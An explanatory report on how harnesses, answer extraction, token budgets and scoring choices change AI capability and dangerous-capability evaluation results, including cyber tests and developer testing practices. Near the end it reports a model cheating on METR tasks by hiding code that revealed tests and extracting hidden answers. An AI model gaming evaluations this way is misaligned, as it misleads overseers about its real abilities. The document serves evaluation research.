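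Gringras wrote a marking program for a smaller test of commercial agent software. If the program found no clearly marked answer, it looked for any capital letter standing alone. When a reply began "I can determine that...", it recorded the answer as option I, although the question had only options A and B. Because one software package produced long replies and another usually produced a single letter, this error made the two appear to differ by 48 points. Fixing the program cut the gap to 15 points.

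In the same test, the code that loaded the BBQ questions left out the answer options, so no model ever chose "unknown". This looked like strong evidence of bias. Gringras found both faults by reading the prompts and replies. A check that repeated the statistical analysis in many ways had missed the fault with the letter I.

In 2023, some of Anthropic's models got a bias score of zero on BBQ because they weren't answering the questions. The score had looked like progress, and Anthropic discovered the problem after a colleague who had helped create the test asked whether the models were answering at all. Anthropic also found that changing option labels from (A) to (1) or [A], or adding a space before an answer, could change MMLU accuracy by about 5%.

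Strict extraction can push a score below chance. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond, a test of four-option science questions, unless the reply contains "Answer:" and a letter in the required form. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, although random guessing would give 25%. If the model's answers were at least as good as guesses, it lost at least 40% of the marks it would otherwise have earned because of formatting. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting how many replies the extraction program could not read and checking a sample of them by hand.

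### Tests of dangerous knowledge

Developers also use multiple choice to test for dangerous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The Safety Gap Toolkit (2025)* scores answers much as the original MMLU code does, by checking which of the four letters has the highest probability of coming first in the model's reply. This avoids extraction errors, but the model can't reason before answering, so the score may understate what a reasoning model can do.

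The method is still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses multiple choice and probabilities for WMDP's 408 chemistry questions. It warns that the scores do not directly show whether one model would be more useful than another for misusing chemicals.

Gringras predicts that multiple-choice tests inaccurately measure how dangerous models are. Gringras also predicts that a harness that splits up a harmful request will scatter the signs of harmful intent, while instructions to review for safety will trigger refusals. Gringras tested none of these predictions, arguing that the experiments could reveal new methods of attack, and says it is unclear whether format would affect these tests by the same amount or even in the same direction.

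MMLU is probably the best guide to WMDP because both test knowledge. If WMDP behaves the same way, its multiple-choice options make models look more knowledgeable than open questions would, which errs on the side of caution in a safety test. Faulty answer extraction is more worrying because it makes a model look less knowledgeable. Neither format shows whether a model could guide someone through a long procedure.

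Someone could test the prediction about format by asking the same dangerous-knowledge questions with and without answer options. Not every question makes sense without the options, so *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to pick out the WMDP biology questions that do. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) used WMDP alongside a separate set of open questions about procedures. Using both gives a broader picture of the model, but it cannot show how much the format matters because the questions differ too.

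### Does one format treat models equally?

HELM's plain prompt left out a conversation layout that Claude was trained on, an omission that would not have affected a model trained without that layout. Most companies' services now add the model's conversation layout automatically, but an evaluator who downloads an open model may still have to add it by hand.

Gringras's sycophancy results show how much a shared format can affect a comparison. These are the percentages of answers that did not simply agree with the user:

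| Model | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points with multiple-choice questions but trails it by 15 points with open questions. The leading model also depended on the setup in the GAIA experiment. The reason for the reversal between question formats is unknown, because Gringras could not see which formats the companies had used in training.

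Opus was also the main tool Gringras used to write the evaluation software, and Gringras acknowledges that many small choices about prompts and answer extraction may have suited it. Leaving Opus out of the analysis reduces the average map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6, but this cannot show whether the software gave Opus an advantage over the other models. Gringras recommends repeating the study with software built using a different model.

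If each company chose its own format, it could pick the one that gave its model the highest score. In 2023, Anthropic complained that some developers raised their MMLU scores by adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning, which made comparisons between companies unreliable.

Evaluators would do better to give every model the same questions and grade the answers by the same standard, while using the conversation layout each developer documents for its customers. As with harnesses, they should try more than one version, both multiple-choice and open, before ranking the models, and publish both scores.

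## Cyber tests in which better tools changed the result

Cybersecurity is one of the main areas of dangerous-capability testing. It is useful for studying harnesses because in many cyber tasks a program either crashes or doesn't, so testers with different tools can still agree on what counts as a success. In 2024, researchers at Google retested models on a Meta benchmark and raised one score from 0.05 to 1.00. UK AISI has since raised scores by giving models larger budgets, and Anthropic has found that a newer model can sometimes manage without tools that people had to build for earlier ones.

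### Meta's test and Google's retest

In April 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. One part tested whether models could exploit weaknesses in small programs. Meta generated most of these programs at random so that models could not have memorized the answers. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to find an input too long for the memory reserved for it. The model got half marks if the input changed a neighboring value, and full marks if the new value fell within a specified range.

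In *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), Meta gave the model a program's source code and required a reply with a single field containing the answer. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right. Meta tested GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 because GPT-4 did not support this format. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests. The paper concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt this kind of attack or defense.

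Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) published a retest. They worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in software, and they thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. A human researcher makes a guess, tries it and learns from the result. Their harness, Naptime, let the model reason at length and gave it a tool for browsing source code, a Python interpreter, a debugger for watching the program run, and automatic checking of its answers. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. These are the buffer overflow scores, with the best result counted when a model had 20 attempts:

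| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Project Zero's headline gain of "up to 20x" compares the 0.05 in Meta's paper with the 1.00 that GPT-4 Turbo reached in Naptime with ten or more attempts. The score rose about fourteenfold, from 0.05 to 0.71, when both setups had one attempt, and fivefold when both had 20. Extra attempts could not have produced the whole gain, because every success with Meta's prompt over repeated attempts earned only half marks. Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at around 0.50.

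The harness also changed how the models compared. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched GPT-4 Turbo and was far ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The GPT models' replies varied more, so those replies were more likely to have a length that earned half marks. In Naptime, Gemini 1.5 Pro almost matched GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved. Glazunov and Brand thought smaller models had trouble combining several tools correctly in one attempt.

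Some of the smaller models' difficulty came from the instructions. Meta's prompt left out the fact that the model had to exploit a weakness, and Naptime's prompt still left this out. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72. An evaluator who had stopped at 0.26 could easily have concluded that the model was too weak to use the tools.

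### A gain that partly came from the test

In another group of tests, the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. Project Zero reported that GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with 20 attempts, compared with an earlier top score of 0.24. Not all of this increase came from the tools.

Memory errors do not always cause a visible crash, so Glazunov and Brand added a standard debugging aid that detects them. With Meta's prompt and one attempt, the aid alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32. Naptime's tools then raised it only to 0.36. They helped much more when the model had 20 attempts, raising the score from 0.42 with Meta's prompt to 0.76.

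They also noticed that many of the generated programs had an unintended, much easier way to crash. Without that shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's score in Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55, against 0.32 with Meta's prompt. Better tools still made a clear difference, but a retest meant to show that scores were too low had also produced one that was too high. Glazunov and Brand deserve credit for checking their successes as well as their failures and publishing both sets of results.

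Project Zero did not train GPT-4 Turbo and had no special knowledge of it. Its main advantage was knowing how people find vulnerabilities, which was enough to get a large improvement from the model. But it left out Mistral's models because it could not get Naptime to work reliably with the company's service. Mistral's engineers might have fixed that connection quickly.

Bhatt and colleagues underestimated how well GPT-4 Turbo could do on their own test, but their practical conclusion was more defensible. Glazunov and Brand also thought models needed substantial progress before they could help much with everyday security research. Real software is large, and a researcher has to find a promising place to look before trying to exploit anything.

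That progress came fairly quickly. Google Project Zero's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* announced that Naptime's successor had found a vulnerability in a widely used open-source project, though the team thought a conventional testing program written for that project would probably have worked at least as well. By May 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into working exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic decided against a general release of the model partly because of concern about this ability, which was one of its main reasons.

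### What 59% means on AISI's range

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that an agent has to break into and move through. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over, and would take a person about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that the range has about 20 machines and that the agent starts without any passwords. AISI counts the steps completed, which is more informative than a pass-or-fail score when few attempts reach the end.

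OpenAI cites AISI's finding that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its ranges by up to 59%, with no plateau. OpenAI doesn't say whether this is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points, but it is almost certainly relative. On a 32-step range, a gain of 59 percentage points would be about 19 steps, but Claude Opus 4.6, the best model AISI had tested before Mythos Preview, averaged only 16 steps in total with the full 100 million tokens. A relative increase of 59% would be a rise from about 10 steps to 16, which is plausible.

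Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole range in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10. The later version also solved AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had failed in the ordinary office-network part of Cooling Tower, so that failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

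With ten attempts, small differences in the number of complete solutions mean little. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had solved The Last Ones twice, while AISI's later post gives three solutions. AISI ran several models 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only 5 times up to 100 million, so their averages at the higher budget are less reliable.

Because performance did not plateau, it is hard to give a single score. Evaluators often report the score at which extra spending stops helping, but METR points out that this score is not well defined if performance never levels off. AISI can report how well a model does with 100 million tokens, and it expects the model to do better with more.

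### A larger budget needs a harness that can use it

AISI found a similar effect on shorter tasks. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each reran part of their private cyber tests with much larger limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

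Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time AISI doubled the token budget. If each doubling adds 4 points, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens, about 3.3 doublings, adds about 13 points. Adding another 13 would take a billion tokens. Evaluators can't pay for this indefinitely, but if they stop while the score is still rising at that rate, they haven't measured the most the model can do.

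These experiments used compaction, which lets an agent continue after its context window fills. Evaluators have to change the harness and the token budget together. Suppose a model has a 200,000-token context window, each step adds 1,000 tokens, and the model rereads the whole history at every step. It reads 1,000 tokens on the first step, 2,000 on the second, and about 20 million in total by step 200, when the window fills. If the harness ends the attempt there, raising the budget from 20 million tokens to 100 million makes no difference. An evaluator could mistake the unchanged result for a plateau in the model's ability.

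OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better with compaction on the company's own cyber ranges. It later made a similar case about GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but in the cyber tests it was looking for a higher score on a dangerous ability, which could lead to stricter safeguards.

AISI could not say how much of its gains came from the harness rather than the model. Newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of harness, so the model clearly matters. AISI also warned that the effect might be specific to cyber tasks, since METR's results suggest that extra tokens help less on some software engineering tasks.

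For its long-term trend, AISI still limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness. It knows that this understates what the models can do, but the setup lets it compare new models with results from previous years. It also keeps the test from becoming too easy, since without the limit the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it.

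Newer models benefit more from large budgets, so a trend measured with a small budget probably understates the progress between generations.

### From a custom toolkit to standard tools

On AISI's ranges, the model used tools that people had prepared. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested a newer model without a specialized toolkit.

In June 2025, Anthropic and the university's researchers reported tests of six models on ten simulated networks, each with 25 to 50 machines. With ordinary tools, no model carried out a full attack, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied even one file from a network. The researchers had built a toolkit, Incalmo, that converts a model's general instructions into specific commands. With Incalmo, models fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised another four.

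Incalmo did a large part of the technical work. Its builders had made some of its tools with these networks in mind, and said Incalmo would need new ones to threaten real networks. The result shows that the models could plan an attack if something else handled the details, but it probably overstates how well they would do with a toolkit built by someone who didn't know the targets.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on "a minority of the networks" without Incalmo, using only a command line on a machine with widely available security tools (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*). In a simulation of the breach at the credit agency Equifax, the model recognized a publicly known flaw and wrote its own code to exploit it.

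In Anthropic's detailed comparison, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Equifax simulation in only two of five attempts. Without the toolkit, it could make no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested, so it succeeded on at most four. The announcement said that Sonnet 4.5 could extract all of the simulated personal data, but the detailed comparison lists only "2+" database files for its run. Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo had taken all 48.

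Sonnet 3.5 performed much worse without the toolkit. It searched the machine it was already on, decided that its environment was too restricted, and gave up before looking for the target network. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 3.5 lacked the technical knowledge to exploit the flaw. The run is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the model never reached the stage that required the knowledge. METR's guidelines would treat an early exit with plenty of budget left as a fault to fix. A reminder to look at the target network could have shown whether Sonnet 3.5 also lacked the knowledge.

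Sonnet 4.5 certainly did more of the work itself than the other model, but some of its lead with standard tools may have come from persistence. Anthropic's comparison also doesn't include results for Sonnet 4.5 with the Incalmo toolkit on the Equifax simulation, so it is hard to tell how much it would still have helped.

Anthropic described the Carnegie Mellon tests more cautiously earlier, when it released Sonnet 4.5. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that the model consistently outperformed Sonnet 4 but still had "a critical gap" in mostly autonomous attacks. Both accounts can be true, because a model can succeed on a few networks and fail on most. But someone who read only the earlier account would not have known that the model could already carry out a full attack on some networks with free tools.

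A standard command line has an advantage in comparing different companies' models because nobody designed it around any one of them. It also takes little work to set up.

### The setup a real attacker could build

Attackers will use whatever tools they can find, buy or write, so the "capable user" who defines a model's ceiling should be a realistic attacker. Meta's single-reply format was far weaker than a realistic attacker's setup, because any attacker could run a program and try again. But a toolkit with functions written for one simulated network may be stronger than anything an attacker would have ready for a real network.

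Evaluators may need more than one setup, because testing only with a commercial coding agent, as a beginner might use it, would miss the most serious threats. If they used only a harness as good as a state intelligence service could build, though, they might overstate how much the model helps everyone else.

In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes operations in which several AI agents explored networks, exploited flaws and extracted data, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. One Russian espionage group had a system that automatically rebuilt its tools when security software detected them. An evaluation that gives one model only a command line would understate what such a group can do.

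Attackers can also have a model build the harness. AISI's specialists used OpenAI's Codex to write a custom harness when they tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. If an ordinary coding product can do this work, a shortage of engineers may not hold attackers back for long.

A realistic test needs more than a realistic harness. AISI's ranges and the Carnegie Mellon networks have no active defenders, and AISI does not penalize agents for actions that would set off an alarm. These omissions make the tests easier than a real attack, while a weak harness makes them harder, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out. AISI is adding monitoring and automated defenses to its ranges.

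Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability would leave some of the risk unknown. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points out that risk also depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much damage they would do. An attack might work in a test but be too slow, conspicuous or expensive for attackers to use.

### When a 2% success rate is high

Part of that gap can be filled by measuring what a success costs. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, the company defines expected cost per success as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If c is the average cost of an attempt and p is the chance of success, this is

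expected cost per success = c / p

Irregular gives results for an advanced model on two of its challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse of a cryptographic method | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The cryptography challenge has the lower success rate, but an attacker could expect to solve it for less than a quarter of what the other challenge would cost. Many criminals could afford either amount, even though both success rates look low. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat challenges like these as practically solved.

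The difference in cost is partly due to the setup. Irregular allowed 100 steps on the cryptography challenge and 1,000 on the network one, and failed attempts often ran to the limit. The success rates may also come from very few successes. A rate of 4.16%, for example, could come from one success in 24 attempts. With so little data, the true cost could be several times higher or lower.

The expected cost is an average, so an attacker might have to spend more. At a 1.7% success rate, one success takes about 59 attempts on average, but 59 attempts give only a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A 95% chance takes 175 attempts, or about $667, which is still cheap but three times the figure in the table.

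The formula helps explain why a realistic attacker might invest in better tools. Suppose an attack costs $5 per attempt and works 1% of the time, so a success costs $500. If a toolkit that costs $20,000 to build raises the success rate to 20%, the attempts needed for a success cost only $25, and the toolkit pays for itself after 43 successes. Someone with a single target probably wouldn't build it, but a group attacking hundreds of companies would. An evaluator who measured $500 with the basic harness would greatly overestimate that group's costs.

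AISI and Irregular also used cost per success to study token budgets. With a very small budget, a model rarely finishes, so each success is expensive. Raising the budget lowers the cost per success at first, then increases it as hopeless attempts run for longer. AISI suggests looking for the budget where this cost is lowest. This is a good way to find the cheapest attack, but a larger budget may still raise the success rate, so an attacker who gets only one chance could sensibly pay for many more tokens.

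Irregular makes a similar distinction between attackers. Cost matters most to a group that can try many targets, retry after failures and face few consequences. If a state attacking one well-defended system is detected even once, it may lose its means of access or cause a political crisis. For that attacker, a high chance of success within a few attempts matters more than saving a few hundred dollars.

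Cost per success is least helpful when a model never succeeds, because it is then undefined. Irregular treats consistent failure as a likely limit on ability, and recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since failing after $10,000 of attempts means much more than failing after $2. But a model that fails 100 out of 100 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 3%, which would be $133 per success at $4 per attempt.

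Reporting costs can make comparisons between companies' models fairer, because models divide text into tokens differently and companies charge different prices for them. But costs change when a company changes its prices, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well. METR describes a related measure, the least an evaluator must spend for an agent to reach a chosen score. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compare security agents at fixed levels of spending. They object that evaluators usually report peak performance with generous budgets.

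Their complaint seems to contradict AISI's, which is that the usual budgets are too small. Publishing the success rate and cost at several budgets would address both. Readers could look at the low end if they worry about cheap, widespread attacks, or the high end if they worry about a well-funded attacker. Some developers have started to publish costs. Anthropic gave the average cost per attempt on one cyber test of Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.2's cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

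## Developers that test their own models and instruct outside testers

Project Zero got far better results from GPT-4 Turbo than Meta had, but it had to use the model as OpenAI sold it. A developer can change the model itself and knows how it was trained. It also has more at stake in the result than an outside tester. By mid-2026, OpenAI was giving outsiders written instructions for testing its models. The instructions provide some of the developer's knowledge, but testers still have to trust the company about the rest.

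### What a developer can do with its own model

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how AI developers test for dangerous capabilities. Some keep a "low-refusal" version of a model just for testing. The Forum says this is useful because attackers with few resources can often get past refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat them) or some basic retraining. With a low-refusal version of model B4, which spent many of its hacking attempts apologizing, AISI could have found out whether the model could solve the challenges.

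The developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow kind of task. Suppose a model knows a lot about a laboratory procedure but gives vague answers about what to do when the procedure goes wrong. After training on worked examples of troubleshooting, it might use that knowledge much more reliably on new problems. A determined attacker with a copy of the model could fine-tune it in the same way.

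The Forum advises testers to work closely with the post-training teams, who turn a newly trained network into a usable product. These teams can reproduce the tool format the model was trained on, whereas the evaluators of o1 had to learn about its formatting problems from failed attempts.

Anyone can retrain an open model, but outsiders need the developer's help to retrain a private one. It is less clear how much developers actually do. The Forum describes practice across the field without specifying what each company does, and says only that test versions "potentially" include extra fine-tuning.

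According to the Forum, most developers keep the staff who assess models separate from the staff who build them, and some add reviewers who challenge the assessors' methods. This helps with objectivity, but it is in tension with the advice to work closely with post-training teams. The people who know best how to raise a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities may also be working on a launch that a high score would delay.

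### High scores for customers, low scores for regulators of risk

High scores help sell models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can require a developer to add safeguards or stop development. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability in cybersecurity needs stronger security controls and protections against misuse. For a Critical model, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes some of the measures the Critical rating involved. OpenAI encrypted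 saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use, and paused internal projects that did not yet comply. It also began monitoring the model's tool use for customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

The system card warns that Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench may be too high because the model had seen some old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one it remembered. A company that wanted to avoid a Critical rating could have emphasized this problem. OpenAI still gave Astra the rating, partly because of newer tests that used flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

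These incentives give outsiders reason to be suspicious, but they don't show that a company has distorted a score. It is easier to check whether companies inflate public scores, because an outsider can rerun a public test.

### Checking whether companies inflate their scores

Epoch AI compared companies' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, with scores from its own runs. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight companies, all released from 2023 to 2025.

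| Model | Company's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

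Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that the company had endorsed.

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by the standard error of its own score, a measure of how much that score might vary by chance. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have been statistically significant. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest positive result, at 2.8 / 2.8 = 1, and none of the differences was significant. Epoch AI also found no evidence that companies had inflated their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

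The test would have caught large exaggerations but not small ones. The standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a company could have added about 4 to 6 points to its score before the difference became significant. Six of the eight differences are positive, but the average is about 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

A more serious limitation is that GPQA Diamond needs very little adaptation. The model reads a question and chooses an answer, so a developer has few ways to help it. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness and reasoning effort, and a company that wants to impress customers could truthfully report the higher score. Epoch AI's comparison is good evidence that leading companies honestly report scores on tests like GPQA Diamond, but it could not detect a favorable choice of harness or benchmark.

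### The case that companies don't try hard enough on danger tests

Critics have long complained that companies put too little effort into tests on which they would prefer a low score. After OpenAI released o1, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the model's scores on the company's danger tests were too low to be a serious measure of its ability. He also objected that OpenAI had largely tested something other than the final model for its safety report.

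Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should train special versions of their models to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, and then test those versions. Otherwise, he argued, companies would underestimate the risk. Only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and Adler found little public evidence that it was doing them.

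One reader who had worked on early danger tests replied that colleagues in 2022 had expected to add fine-tuning eventually, but almost three years later it still wasn't the norm. Another objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because people later build better harnesses for it. Adler agreed but said that companies sometimes already have specialized versions and don't seem to test those either.

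OpenAI's April 2025 framework promises less than Adler wanted. It calls for the strongest settings, the best available harnesses and a version of the model that almost never refuses, but it mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if the company plans to release the model's weights. This limit makes sense for attackers who can use the model only through OpenAI's service and can't retrain it, but less sense for a thief who has copied the weights. METR's guidelines include some retraining to account for such theft.

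The Astra system card supports Adler's main point. OpenAI says it used prompting and different harnesses to draw out dangerous capabilities, and that fine-tuning, among other things, might have revealed more. The capabilities assessment doesn't describe any version trained specifically for a dangerous task.

OpenAI was much more careful about refusals. On a private test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% on 60 questions, well below the danger threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer as correct, which raised the score to 90%. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refused or incomplete ones. Leaving out those 16 questions would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%, which is also above the threshold. Safety training had lowered the original score, and taking it at face value would have wrongly placed the model below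 the threshold.

For several tests of more advanced biological skills, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals. In one test, the model had to predict how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses would enter cells from different mammals. Regular Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45, both below the threshold of 0.75, so refusals probably don't explain the low score. Specialized training might have raised it, but OpenAI did not report trying that.

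OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the company also runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound on capability. It runs its tests of harmful replies at the lowest available setting, since most people use the model with little reasoning. The Astra system card more accurately calls capability results obtained at maximum effort a lower bound.

### A dangerous result from the developer's own test

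OpenAI's own experts tested whether Astra reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so OpenAI could have influenced the result through them if it had wanted to keep the model below that threshold. The experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra ran in the standard Codex harness with web access and up to 64 helper agents, and the experts were not allowed to give it ideas.

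After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, the outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's targets differed from OpenAI's, and its tests had no internet access, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's setup was better. Still, OpenAI found strong evidence of a dangerous ability that Irregular's tests had not shown.

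This is a strong counterexample to the idea that companies always hold back when testing for dangerous capabilities. If an ordinary harness shows that a model exceeds a threshold, a specially trained version isn't needed to prove it. Adler's criticism about missing fine-tuning therefore applies where OpenAI decided that Astra was below a threshold, as it did for Critical biological capability and High capability in AI self-improvement.

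On one self-improvement test, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. It scored 78%, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High capability. An outsider can't easily find out whether a few weeks of training on similar bugs would have raised the score to that threshold.

### OpenAI's instructions for outside testers

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI separates three claims that a test might support and recommends a harness for each:

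| Claim | Recommended setup | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | How the testers drew out its ability, how much effort they allowed, and why the setup is realistic |
| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared conditions, costs and known limitations |
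| Safeguards can resist an attack | The strongest credible attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount | Which safeguards were active, how the attack worked, and how much effort it took |

Under these rules, a tester could not use a low score from a deliberately plain harness as evidence that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, it wants testers to report the result as a lower bound.

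The advice is convenient for OpenAI in a public contest such as ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI also applies it to cyber tests, where it would have been easier for the company not to mention that scores were too low.

OpenAI also said it was giving evaluators specific advice on how to get the best performance from its models. It asks them to run at least one baseline in Codex, so that they don't test its models only through a bare interface that few customers would use for such work. For comparisons between companies, it suggests Codex as one possible shared harness because its code is open.

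METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) notes that Codex's makers optimized it for OpenAI's own models. If Codex is the shared harness, a rival's model could lose more points than OpenAI's does, even though both run the same code. The playbook's other option, a fixed set of several harnesses, would be fairer if the set included harnesses from more than one company.

Testing in OpenAI's Codex harness can also set a lower minimum for a model's performance than the harness's name suggests. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model made for coding. The model had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's own harness, but METR's preliminary estimate in Codex was under an hour. The tasks weren't exactly the same, but METR thought the model would still have done significantly worse in Codex if they had been. It suspected that Codex suited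 a somewhat different way of working.

A tester who treated the Codex baseline as good enough would have badly underestimated this model. OpenAI asks for the baseline only as a starting point, and the later comparison with GPT-5 showed no clear difference between Codex and METR's harness. METR admitted that its code for running Codex and Claude Code was "still rough around the edges" and thought small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, might improve results moderately. A developer's instructions could help with such problems.

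### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR says OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up Codex for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with access to the model's raw private reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model (OpenAI's term for one without the usual refusals). METR had much less help with o1-preview, and it ran out of time while its own repairs were still raising the model's score.

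But Sol often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its practice submissions that revealed the tests its final answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
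|---|---:|---:|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same set of attempts, so a change of harness doesn't explain the differences. Scoring alone can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks, with three honest successes, three successful cheats and four failures. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%. Without the cheating attempts, it is three out of seven, or 43%. If cheating counts as success, it is 60%.

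If the model succeeds on 30% of the longest tasks in the test, its time horizon is shorter than those tasks, because the horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If it succeeds on 60%, METR has to estimate the horizon by extending a curve beyond its data, and a few changed scores can add hundreds of hours to the estimate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

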